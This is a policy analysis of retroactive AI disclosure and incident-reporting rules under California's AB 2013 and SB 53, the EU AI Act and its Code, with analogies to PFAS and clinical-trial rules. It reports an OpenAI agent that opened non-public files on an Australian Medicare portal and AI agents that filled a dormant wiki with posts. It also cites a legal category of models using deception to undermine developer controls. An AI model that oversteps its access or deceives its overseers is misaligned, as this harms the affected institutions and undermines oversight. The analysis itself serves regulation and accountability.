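AB 2013 is harder to apply when a service continues but the models behind it change. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and has replaced its underlying model many times. The law covers any "system or service", which allows two interpretations. If the "service" is ChatGPT, the data used to train it arguably include the data for models that OpenAI retired long ago. If each model is a separate "system", the law may have stopped covering those models when OpenAI withdrew them.

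The question has had little practical effect so far. The law firm Davis+Gilbert points out that AB 2013 contains no penalty or enforcement mechanism of its own, and the developers' published summaries are too general for anyone to tell which systems they cover. The drafter of a law with daily fines would need to settle the question, and could do so by adding either "and available to the public on or after the application date" or "whether or not the developer still offers it".

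An earlier federal bill, Representative Adam Schiff's Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024, had no look-back date. It would have required developers to send the Register of Copyrights a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted works in their training data at least 30 days before release. For systems already available to consumers, the notice would have been due within 30 days of the law taking effect, however old the system was. The bill didn't pass. It would have covered the most old systems and given developers the least time to comply, and the information it required is among the hardest to reconstruct. A developer that had scraped billions of pages in 2020 could hardly have identified the copyrighted works among them in a month.

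### What developers published for California

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted documentation by the January deadline, according to Davis+Gilbert. The documents are an early indication of what a look-back date achieves when a law doesn't specify how developers should describe their past work.

OpenAI published one short summary for all its systems, which doesn't name any model or version. It says that the datasets contain "trillions of tokens", that some of the data may be protected by copyright, and that collection continues. It gives 2021 as the year in which OpenAI first used the datasets to develop systems. Since the company had already released GPT-3 in 2020, that date presumably refers only to systems within the look-back period, but the summary doesn't explain it. Readers can't tell which data OpenAI used for a 2022 model and which it added for a 2025 model. The summary refers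 them to the company's system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside individual models.

Anthropic's document is longer and goes through the statutory items in order. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) compares it with OpenAI's and finds that neither company identifies specific datasets. Both describe broad categories, such as public web pages, data from third parties, data from users and synthetic data. Of the two, only Anthropic says that it collects public web content with a general-purpose crawler.

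Anthropic's document refers to "current Claude models" and directs readers to each model's own card for the collection period, which varies by version. OpenAI's text does less to distinguish between models. However, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, the critic Tyler Johnston reports finding no collection period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model. He also found no dates of first use in either document. The word "current" also leaves it unclear whether Anthropic's document covers the Claude models of 2023.

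Johnston's criticism about size is more serious. Anthropic describes its datasets as comprising "billions of tokens", while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Johnston believes Anthropic's figure is too low by a factor of at least 10,000. The exact factor is debatable, but readers can learn almost nothing about a modern model from "billions", and they can't use it to tell an early model from a recent one.

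He also lists data that belongs in a full account of the years since 2022, including the pirated book collections that came to light in litigation against Anthropic and the printed books that the company bought and scanned. Anthropic could reply that a high-level summary need not include such detail, and it does acknowledge in its document that the data may include material covered by other people's intellectual property rights. The omission still matters for a look-back date, because the main reason to require disclosure about 2022 and 2023 is that the public doesn't know what developers used then, and it learns very little about that from these summaries.

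xAI, whose request to suspend the law during its lawsuit failed, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports, made what it calls a limited disclosure "as a precaution". Its court filing identifies this disclosure as the safety framework that xAI (2025) dated 30 December. The framework's introduction presents it as compliance with SB 53 and refers to "xAI's AI models, such as Grok" without distinguishing versions. The filing itself is more informative about which models the look-back covers: Grok-1 in November 2023, Grok-2 in August 2024, Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 in July 2025. Johnston considers xAI's and OpenAI's disclosures as vague as Anthropic's, and often less detailed.

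None of the three companies has given California separate accounts of its old and new models. This doesn't prove that the records are gone. A company might keep a summary vague because it has lost the information, wants to protect a secret, or didn't spend much time on the document, and a reader couldn't tell from the summary which reason applied.

In Europe the same companies publish a separate document for each model. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives the version name, the date xAI planned to place the model on the EU market and a size range for the text data (more than 10 trillion tokens). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* also covers one model. These summaries show that the companies will separate models when a form requires it, but both models are new, so the summaries don't show how well the European approach works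 for old ones. California's law requires no particular form, and requiring a field for the model's name and release date would probably have improved the California summaries more than moving the look-back date.

### Stating what is missing

The Commission requires providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 to use their best efforts to complete the training-data summary. If some information is still unavailable, or retrieving it would impose a disproportionate burden, the provider may leave it out but must state the gap in the summary and justify it.

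What a developer can disclose about an older model depends on which files survive. Suppose a developer trained a model in 2022 on a public web archive, a licensed collection of news articles and pages from its own crawler. It can name the archive, and the licence contract identifies the news publisher. The crawler's logs are gone, so the developer has no ready list of the domains it scraped. If it still has the pages with their web addresses, it can count the domains again, and a company with the resources to train a large model would find it hard to argue that this is disproportionate. If it has deleted the pages too, it can't recover the list, and the summary should give the period of collection and the crawler's name, if known, and explain that the domain list no longer exists.

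This is better than California's silence, because readers can tell information a developer has lost from information it chose not to provide. It is also fair to the developer, which can comply fully without the missing file.

The weakness is that only the provider knows how hard it looked. "Disproportionate" has no numerical threshold, and a provider that doesn't want to disclose something has a reason to exaggerate the burden of searching. The regulator can ask questions, but it can't search the provider's archives for a file it doesn't suspect exists. A useful gap statement would therefore specify what is missing, roughly when and why the provider lost it, where the provider looked, and what it can estimate instead.

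Developers may also delete records once they know that a law is coming. The EU passed the AI Act in June 2024, more than three years before the deadline for old models. A developer that deleted its crawl logs in 2022 broke no disclosure rule and could not have known that anyone would want them, but one that deleted them in 2026 had ample warning and should not have the same excuse. Drafters can address this by requiring developers to preserve any relevant records they still hold when the law enters into force, well before any report is due. This duty is not retroactive because it applies only to future deletions, and it costs much less than reconstructing lost records.

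A duty to keep records should cover records about the data, but not necessarily the data itself. Privacy law may require a developer to delete personal information, and a court settlement can also require it to delete data. Johnston notes that Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated book datasets. A developer that must delete a dataset can still keep a record of what the dataset contained, how large it was and which models it was used for.

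### The American rule on PFAS

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has faced the same problem with chemicals. PFAS are long-lasting synthetic chemicals found in products such as non-stick coatings, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. In a December 2019 law, Congress ordered the agency to collect information from everyone who had manufactured them in any year since 2011. The EPA issued its rule in October 2023. Because importing counts as manufacturing, a company could have to report on goods it had imported twelve years earlier.

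The rule requires companies to report the chemicals' identities, uses, quantities and by-products, their effects on health and the environment, workers' exposure and methods of disposal. A company must report what is "known to or reasonably ascertainable by" it, which means what it possesses or controls and what a reasonable person in a similar position might be expected to possess, control or know. It may have to search its files and ask its suppliers, but it doesn't have to test old products. If it cannot determine something, it can give a reasonable estimate or report that the information is not known or reasonably ascertainable.

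This standard would suit AI disclosures well. The Commission's rule focuses on the provider's effort and the cost of retrieving the information. The EPA's adds a comparison with other companies in the same position, which makes it harder for a company to defend a false claim that it doesn't have the information. If most developers of large models in 2023 kept a list of their main datasets, a developer that claimed to have none would have to explain why. The same test would require less for models from 2019, when record-keeping practices were less settled.

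The rule shows how broad coverage can make retroactive reporting expensive. In 2021 the EPA estimated that reporting would cost industry about $11 million, but by the final rule of 2023 the estimate had risen to around $800 million. The look-back date was 2011 in both versions. Most of the increase came from companies that import finished goods containing PFAS, whose costs the first estimate had largely left out. Many of these companies had never known which chemicals were in the products they bought, and some would spend money on searches only to report that they had found nothing.

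The EPA postponed the reporting period more than once. In November 2025 it proposed exemptions for imported finished goods, for products containing PFAS at concentrations of 0.1% or less, and for certain by-products, impurities and research chemicals. It expected these changes to remove most of the cost. People who want to know where PFAS ended up have good reason to object, since most consumers encounter the chemicals through finished goods. But Congress's 2011 cut-off date stayed the same, and the agency sought to save money by covering fewer companies and products.

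The nearest equivalent in AI is a company that adapted somebody else's model. AB 2013 defines a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" a system, and Goodwin warns that the law may apply well beyond the makers of large models. A small firm that fine-tuned an open model in 2023 can describe the data it added but may have no way of learning what the original developer used. AB 2013 limits the documentation to data "used by the developer", and a law that covers models released several years earlier should keep that limit.

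The comparison with the EPA's PFAS rule is inexact because about a dozen companies trained most of the best-known AI models, while tens of thousands or more import goods containing PFAS. A look-back that covers only developers above a high compute threshold should cost far less than the EPA's rule, although no comparable estimate exists for AI.

### Reconstructing the compute of an old run

A developer may be unable to replace a missing list of web domains, but it can usually still calculate how much compute an old training run used from the hardware or the model's architecture.

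For the hardware method, suppose invoices show that the developer used 10,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and engineers recall that the chips achieved about 40% of that speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

C = 10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

For the architecture method, suppose the model has 400 billion parameters and the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Then:

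C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The architecture estimate is about 16% higher than the hardware estimate, which is well within the 30% error that the Commission accepts. Both estimates are far above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Even if the hardware estimate were 30% too high, the run would have used about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer can't know the exact total, but it can be confident that the model is above the threshold.

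The two methods use different records, so it is reassuring when their results agree. Invoices and cluster logs give the number of chips and the hours they ran. The model file gives the number of parameters, and a research paper or an engineer's notes may give the number of tokens. If the results differ by a factor of two or three, one of the inputs is probably wrong, and the developer should find out which before it files a figure.

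Some mistakes are easy to make with an old model, as changes to the example show.

| Change to the example | New estimate |
|---|---|
| The chips achieved 30% of peak speed, not 40% | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| The chips achieved 50% | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| The cluster stood idle for 10 of the 90 days | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| The developer went through the 15 trillion tokens twice | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| The model uses only 100 billion of its parameters for each token | 0.9 × 10^25 |

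The last change has the largest effect on the model's legal position. In a "mixture of experts" design, the model sends each token through only some of its parameters, and the formula should count only those. A developer that used the full 400 billion would report four times the correct figure and place the model above a threshold that its main training run did not reach. Anyone who still has the model file can check how many parameters each token uses. The number of passes through the data is harder to recover, because the finished model contains no record of it.

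The architecture formula also leaves out any compute used to generate synthetic data. The hardware method can include it if the generation ran on the same chips during the same period, but it may then include unrelated experiments too.

### An estimate close to the threshold

A 30% error matters more when the estimate is close to the legal limit. Suppose the best estimate for an old model is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An error of 30% either way gives a range from 0.84 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^25. The European threshold lies inside that range, so the developer can't tell whether the model crossed it.

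The same 10,000 chips running at 40% of peak speed would reach 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in about 35 days. At 30%, they would reach only 0.9 × 10^25. The model's legal position would depend on whether somebody recorded the chips' average performance during those five weeks in 2023.

With a 30% margin, the whole range lies above the threshold only if the estimate exceeds about 1.43 × 10^25, and below it only if the estimate is under about 0.77 × 10^25. For estimates in between, it is uncertain which side of the threshold the model falls on. The real uncertainty for an old model may be greater than 30%, because that margin assumes the developer has reasonable values for every input.

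A law could resolve the doubt by covering every model whose range reaches the threshold, but this would impose the duties meant for larger models on those between 0.77 × 10^25 and 10^25. Covering only models whose entire range is above the threshold could exempt some that actually exceed it. Developers with worse records would be more likely to escape because their ranges would be wider.

It seems best to classify a model by the developer's documented best estimate, and to require a short notice with the calculation whenever the estimate's range includes the threshold. The notice takes almost no work to prepare and lets the regulator question the inputs. The law should also exempt a developer from penalties if it made a careful estimate in good faith and a better one later puts the model on the other side of the threshold. Otherwise a developer with an estimate of 0.95 × 10^25 would risk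 a fine for an error the rules explicitly allow.

### Checking a claim about an old run

A regulator that receives such an estimate may want to verify it, but most of the methods researchers have worked on depend on records that the developer made during training.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the parameters in their memory, in a form that an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each run to show how training produced those snapshots. An inspector could then repeat parts of the run and compare the results. The scheme is designed for future monitoring, and it cannot supply snapshots for a run that finished in 2023 if the chips did not save them at the time.

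Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), studied how a developer could prove which data produced a model. The developer hands over a training transcript, which includes the data, the code and a series of checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training). The verifier can test segments of the transcript. One test checks whether the model performs unusually well on examples it has just seen, as models tend to do for a while. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for data the developer claims to have used shortly before, the claim is suspect. The method also lets a developer commit in advance to the random seed, the starting number for the random choices in training, so that the developer can't pick a convenient one afterwards.

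In experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat. For an old model, it is hard to get the transcript at all. Developers often delete all but a few checkpoints, and without the intermediate ones the verifier has no sequence to test. A developer also cannot commit in advance to a random seed it used three years ago.

Testing the finished model is a poor substitute for missing training records. Researchers can try to infer whether a particular text was in a model's training data, but *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that such tests barely beat random guessing in most of the settings it examined. A model sometimes reproduces a passage word for word, which is good evidence that the passage was in its training data, but failure to reproduce one proves very little. No such test can produce the list of sources that a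 disclosure law requires.

For models trained before the law, a regulator must usually rely on ordinary evidence such as invoices, contracts, published papers, the model file and statements from staff. This evidence is often enough to check training compute to within a factor of two. It is much weaker for training data, because a developer can leave out a source and no surviving document may reveal it.

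For models trained after it takes effect, a law can require developers to keep what a verifier would need. A checkpoint of the 400-billion-parameter model takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100 of them would need 80 terabytes, and several times as much with the extra data needed to resume training from each one. That is affordable for a company that can run 10,000 chips for three months. Developers may reasonably worry about storing so many copies of a valuable model, since a thief could steal any of them. A cheaper option would be to require only the code, the random seed, the order of the data and a cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. A regulator could not repeat the run from the fingerprints, but could use them to check whether a checkpoint the developer hands over years later is the one it saved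 at the time.

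## Safety tests and incidents from before the date

A disclosure law can require more information about an old model's safety than about its training data. A developer that has lost a safety report can usually test the model again, and safety tests tend to improve with time. If it has lost its crawl logs, it can't go back and collect the same web pages.

A new test does not show what the developer knew at release. It may also measure something different from the old test, because developers keep changing the safeguards, instructions and tools around a model. A report of a new test should name the version tested and state whether its safeguards were on.

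An old result can also become more important years later. Suppose that in 2025 a model succeeded at a certain kind of cyberattack in 10% of its attempts, and the developer judged this too unreliable to matter. By 2027, people run the same model inside software that lets it try ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

The old figure was accurate, but the same model now succeeds in up to two out of three cases. The true figure is probably lower, since a model that fails at a task often fails again in the same way. A regulator with the 2025 result would still know which question to ask.

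### Four duties and their cut-offs

Laws on safety evidence can impose four duties, each with a different burden for the owner of an old model.

| Duty | What the developer needs | Suitable cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Publish old test results | The original results, with enough detail to interpret them | A look-back date, with permission to state gaps |
| Test an existing model now | The parameters, staff and computing power | A catch-up deadline for models still in use |
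| Report new findings about an old model | A way to notice them and pass them on | Findings made on or after the application date, whatever the model's age |
| Preserve records | Storage | Records the developer holds when the law enters into force |

Publishing old results is the hardest of these to justify. Developers ran many early tests informally, and some kept only a score. They can also argue that their staff tested frankly because they expected the results to stay inside the company, and that forced publication would make staff more cautious about what they test next. The concern is reasonable if the law requires details that could help an attacker, but much weaker if it requires only a confidential summary. If a legislature wants old results, it should require a list of all tests of a given kind, so that developers can't publish only the reassuring ones.

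A duty to test existing models costs more but raises fewer objections about retroactivity. It makes most sense for models that the developer still offers or uses internally. Models whose parameters the developer has published need separate treatment, because others can keep using them after the developer stops.

New findings are the easiest case, because the developer has the information in hand however old the model is.

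### What California requires for models already in use

SB 53 doesn't generally require developers to publish old test results. It requires a transparency report only for new or substantially modified models, so a model released in 2025 and not substantially modified since never needs one. The statute doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a change is big enough, so the developer partly sets the threshold for its own reports.

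Even for new models, the wording may exclude some earlier tests. The report must summarise assessments conducted "pursuant to" the developer's framework. A developer that tested a model in autumn 2025, adopted its framework in December and released the model in January could argue that it need not summarise the autumn tests. This argument is weak if the developer relied on those tests when it decided to release the model, but the law could have ruled it out by covering every assessment used in that decision.

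Three other duties do apply to models already in use. A large developer must review its published framework at least once a year and send the state summaries of its internal-use assessments, normally every three months. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

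The incident duty is narrower than it sounds. As the California Legislature defines it, a critical safety incident must be one of the following:

- unauthorized access to a model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
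- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Suppose a developer discovers in 2027 that its 2025 model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and nobody has been hurt. The discovery is probably not a critical safety incident, and the developer owes no new transparency report because it hasn't released anything new. If the finding comes from an assessment of internal use, the state will receive a summary within about three months. Otherwise, disclosure depends largely on whether the company's framework commits it to reassess old models.

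A court might also have to decide whether a company breaks SB 53's ban on misleading statements by leaving an outdated assurance on its website. A simpler rule would directly require developers to report any finding that materially changes their published conclusions about a model they still offer or use.

### What the European code requires

The EU's approach is more detailed. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice, asks providers of systemic-risk models to send the AI Office a "Model Report" on each model. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Possible grounds include new tools, more computing power when the model runs, a serious incident, a near miss, or better test methods. The cyberattack example would probably qualify, because ten attempts use more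 computing power than one.

A provider must also update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed. An unmodified old model can therefore go without a scheduled review, but a new discovery about it still requires an update.

| Duty | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Publish old test results | No general duty | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
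| Test existing models again | Only if the framework requires it | When the safety case no longer holds, and every six months for some models |
| Report new findings | Internal-use summaries and critical incidents | Updated Model Reports and serious incidents |
| Preserve records | Unredacted versions of redacted documents, for five years | Test documentation for ten years after release, incident records for at least five years |

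The Code's ten-year rule covers only evaluations "conducted pursuant to this Chapter", so it excludes a provider's tests from 2023, though they may be the only evidence of what the provider knew when it released the model. California has a larger gap, because its five-year rule applies only to information a developer has removed from a published document. Neither text requires a developer to preserve all the safety tests it already holds.

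Providers have good reason to keep records before anything goes wrong. The Code's preamble notes that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a provider hears of it. The risk is especially high for old models, since a company may stop paying attention to their logs once most customers have stopped using them.

The Code also lets a provider use an existing model as a "safe reference model" if it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 and the provider knows enough about it, among other conditions. The reference model doesn't need to have gone through the Code's full risk assessment. If a new model is similarly safe or safer, its provider can skip the six-monthly updates and the public summary. This avoids repeated work on weak models, but it also lets a provider publish less about a new model by comparing it with an old one that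 has few recorded tests. It would be safer to require at least one current test of the old model before a provider relies on it.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a single governance framework explaining how its practices fit both SB 53 and the Code. A large company can evidently prepare for both at once, which weakens the objection that continuing duties would force it to keep a separate safety programme for each jurisdiction.

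### An incident in June, discovered in August

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) opened non-public files on an Australian government portal while researching public medical spending. The portal holds statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the event in August and told the government on 10 September.

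*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an Information Age timeline based on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. The company therefore took at least 29 days to notify the government, which it did almost twelve weeks after the incident.

Now suppose a law had applied from 1 August 2026 and required notice within 15 days.

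| Trigger event | Date | Does the law apply? | Deadline | Notice on 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 18 June | No | None | Voluntary |
| Discovery | By 12 August | Yes, if discovery was on or after 1 August | 27 August at the latest | At least 14 days late |

The discovery rule is better here. The government needed to know in August because it had a portal to repair, regardless of whether the agent had opened the files in June or in August. The rule is also fair to OpenAI, which could have met the deadline after the law began to apply. Under the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, that deadline would have been 17 August.

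A discovery rule can still leave out incidents that a developer already knows about when the law starts to apply. If the law had applied from 1 September, OpenAI would have discovered the incident before that date and wouldn't have had to report it. A drafter can solve this by requiring developers to report, soon after the application date, any serious incident that they know of and haven't yet disclosed. SB 53 doesn't include this requirement. It covers "any critical safety incident" without limiting when it happened, so it seems to cover one from November 2025 that a developer discovered in February 2026. It's less clear what a developer had to do about an incident it discovered in December 2025, before the law applied.

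A law should also specify which time zone determines the date of an event. The event took place early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. An occurrence rule that applied from 19 June would have covered it in Australian time but not in US time.

### What counts as discovery

It is harder to date the discovery of an incident than the incident itself. Software may flag an event on Monday, an engineer may read the alert on Thursday, and a lawyer may agree a week later that it was serious. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". Under the Code, the reporting period starts when a provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The Code also covers cases where the provider suspects this "with reasonable likelihood", so a company that waits for certainty would miss the deadline.

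OpenAI more or less waited for certainty in the Australian case. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He conceded that it would have been better to give partial information. Under the Code, a provider can file an initial report that records what it doesn't yet know. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. OpenAI has since shown that it can give notice quickly. It alerted the state of New South Wales to a later case within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

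A regulator also has to be able to check whether a report met the deadline. California's statute requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, even though the 15 days run from discovery. The Code's list of required information also omits the discovery date. Adding one line to each would fix this.

A more serious weakness of a pure discovery rule is that a developer that never looks for incidents never discovers any, and so never has a duty to disclose. After the July attack on Hugging Face, an American AI company, OpenAI reviewed past agent activity and found the Australian case. Kwon agreed that the Australian breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency.

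Searching old logs is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated chips. The search covers agent tests back to November 2025, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding similar Australian cases.

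A law could therefore require large developers to search the logs they still hold, back to a fixed date, and report what they find. A period of about a year seems reasonable for companies of this size, although smaller ones would need a lighter duty. The legislature should also protect companies that report promptly from some penalties, since a company is less likely to search thoroughly if every discovery adds to its fines.

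Australia will soon have to decide what triggers a duty to report. On 10 November, the government accepted a recommendation that it "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). That wording is more cautious than the Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), which presents mandatory reporting as settled. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and that, until then, companies decide for themselves whether to report.

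Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that OpenAI is not expected to face penalties for the June event, but that the new law may cover similar events in future. This would be sensible if the bill also requires companies to report old incidents they discover later, which Parliament can do without punishing the June conduct.

The trigger date won't help if the definition of an incident is too narrow. The Australian case involved no reported injury and probably would not have met California's definition. It is debatable whether it was a "serious" breach under the Code, and a report would have gone to European authorities, not the Australian government. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes how AI agents filled a dormant wiki with posts. This points to another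 gap, because the Code's categories don't clearly cover misbehaviour that causes no security breach or measurable harm.

The law should also name who receives the notice, because a notice can meet its deadline and still reach nobody who can act on it. OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips, where staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email.

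### Clinical trials completed before the rule

American drug law offers a precedent for old test results, because a company may finish a clinical trial years before anyone can buy the drug. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA) of 2007 requires the sponsors of certain trials to publish "basic results" on ClinicalTrials.gov. These include participants' characteristics and the trial's main outcomes, according to AJMC's *The Lost Decade*. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did not issue its full rule until 2016.

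In that rule, HHS exempted sponsors from publishing basic results for a trial completed after 27 September 2007 and before 18 January 2017 if regulators had not approved the product by the time the trial ended, according to Ropes & Gray's *Federal District Court Holds Clinical Trial Sponsors Must Submit More Data* (2020). The exemption applied even if approval came later. If a company completed a trial in 2010 and began selling the drug in 2012, doctors could prescribe it without ever seeing the results.

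The journalist Charles Seife and others challenged the exemption in *Seife v. HHS*. In 2020 a federal court in New York set aside HHS's interpretation, holding that the statute unambiguously required sponsors to submit these results once regulators approved the product. Mintz's *Clinical Trial Results Will See Daylight* (2020) reports that the court considered it "utterly contrary" to the law's aims to let sponsors withhold negative results about a product that thousands of people might use.

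Sponsors could not easily claim surprise. FDA Law Blog's *Court Determines That Decades Worth of Missing Data Must Be Published* (2020) reports the judge's finding that they had known of the duty since 2007 and that only the 2016 rule indicated otherwise. The court also observed, in a passage quoted in Xconomy's *Court Rules More Trial Data Must Be Posted*, that HHS had issued the rule almost six years after its statutory deadline.

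The case concerned trials completed after Congress had passed the law but before the agency wrote its detailed rule. It shows that an agency cannot add a later cut-off if the statute leaves no room for one. An AI regulator that takes three years to publish a reporting form may therefore be unable to excuse the tests developers ran in the meantime. Because the trials came after the statute, the case doesn't show that a legislature may demand results from before a law was passed.

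The drug law also has a useful trigger for disclosing old tests, which is the product reaching patients. An AI model's early test results, like a drug trial's, become more important once the public can use the product. A legislature could therefore require developers to disclose all significant safety tests of a newly released model, including those from before the application date. That would cover a model tested in 2026 and released in 2027, without requiring an account of every abandoned experiment.

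Practice changed more slowly than the law after the ruling. The court let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decide whether to act against individual sponsors. In July 2020 the National Institutes of Health, which runs the website, published guidance on the results now due, but Mondaq (2020) described enforcement up to then as minimal. Another Mondaq legal note from the period, *New York Judge Holds Additional Clinical Trial Results Must Be Reported*, found no FDA enforcement actions based on the ruling.

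Peter Lurie of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, which opposed the exemption, suggested a way to collect the missing results. Officials could list the products approved during the gap, check whether the website had results for their trials, and write to the sponsors that had posted none. An AI regulator could do the same with a list of released models. It would need staff assigned to send the letters and the power to fine companies that ignored them.

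### Obtaining past facts without a new reporting duty

Governments can sometimes get old safety results by asking individual companies. The EU's AI Office began sending formal information requests in August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* requires providers that follow the Code to keep earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years after release and to supply what the Office requests by its deadline. The Office can therefore request a provider's 2025 documentation for a model, even if the provider has since replaced it.

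A request from the Office must state its legal basis and purpose, and it may cover only what the Office strictly needs for its tasks at that time. If the Office asks about an existing model before the catch-up deadline of August 2027, the provider could argue that there is no breach to investigate yet. That argument is weaker if the old results help explain the risks of a newer model.

In September 2026, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC enforces consumer-protection law, and its general powers let it demand documents and written answers about past conduct without relying on an AI disclosure statute. An old safety test could be evidence if, for example, a company had assured customers that a model was safe when its own results suggested otherwise.

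Such demands are better for investigating a suspected violation than for filling a general lack of information. Investigators choose a company, ask specific questions and can follow up on evasive answers. But they have to know enough to ask, and the public may never see the reply. Under a reporting duty, every covered company has to supply information, including facts that nobody suspected.

Parliaments can obtain records too. In November 2026, at a senator's request, Australia's government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare incident. These were the government's own papers, so they show OpenAI's internal decisions only where the company had described them to officials. An investigator who wanted a fuller account would need the company's logs and messages from June to September, and would have to order the company to preserve them before they were routinely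 deleted.

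## How developers can avoid a cut-off, and how long an exemption matters

Any cut-off date gives developers a reason to try to qualify for the exemption. A developer can rush a release to beat the date, describe a new model as an update of an exempt one, delay publishing the required disclosures until regulators can fine it, or keep an exempt model in service longer than it otherwise would. The European cut-off date of 2 August 2025 is the best test so far of whether developers do these things.

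### Rushing a release

If developers had wanted the two extra years that the EU allows for existing models, releases should have clustered just before the cut-off date. The table lists ten well-known releases from the four weeks on either side of it. The dates are those of the public announcements, which may differ from the day each model became available in the EU.

| 5 July to 1 August 2025 | 2 August to 29 August 2025 |
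|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI), 9 July | gpt-oss (OpenAI), 5 August |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI), 11 July | Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic), 5 August |
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba), 22 July | GPT-5 (OpenAI), 7 August |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai), 28 July | DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek), 21 August |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google), 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Google), 26 August |

Releases do not appear to have clustered just before the cut-off. OpenAI and Anthropic released three models in the first six days after it, although launching a week earlier would have given them until 2027 to comply. The only release with suspicious timing was Google's on 1 August, and it was a slower, more careful mode of a model Google already offered.

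This is weak evidence about cut-offs in general, because the list is short and the Commission could not fine anyone for another year. Developers may rush more if penalties apply from the first day.

The simplest remedy is a shorter catch-up deadline. If existing models must comply six months after new ones, a developer that rushes out a release delays compliance by six months instead of two years. This is harder on developers with several old models and poor records, because they have less time to reconstruct the records. A legislature could instead set the cut-off at the day it publishes the bill, which leaves developers no time to rush out a release. Developers would then have to prepare for duties that the legislature might still change or reject. The shorter deadline seems better for most disclosure duties.

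A drafter should also prevent token releases. If giving a single customer access counts as a release, a developer could give one friendly customer an unfinished model in the week before the cut-off and later sell the finished version under the exemption. The exemption should cover only the version that the public could use on the cut-off date.

### Presenting a new model as an update

Open Future, a European advocacy group, warned in its July 2025 commentary *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that providers might class a "4.5" or "3.1" release as an incremental update of an exempt model and so extend the grace period.

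The Commission's guidelines could allow a developer to avoid a cut-off by continuing to develop an older model. According to *EU AI Act News* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, they treat any further development by the original provider as a continuation of the same model. A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission expects such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

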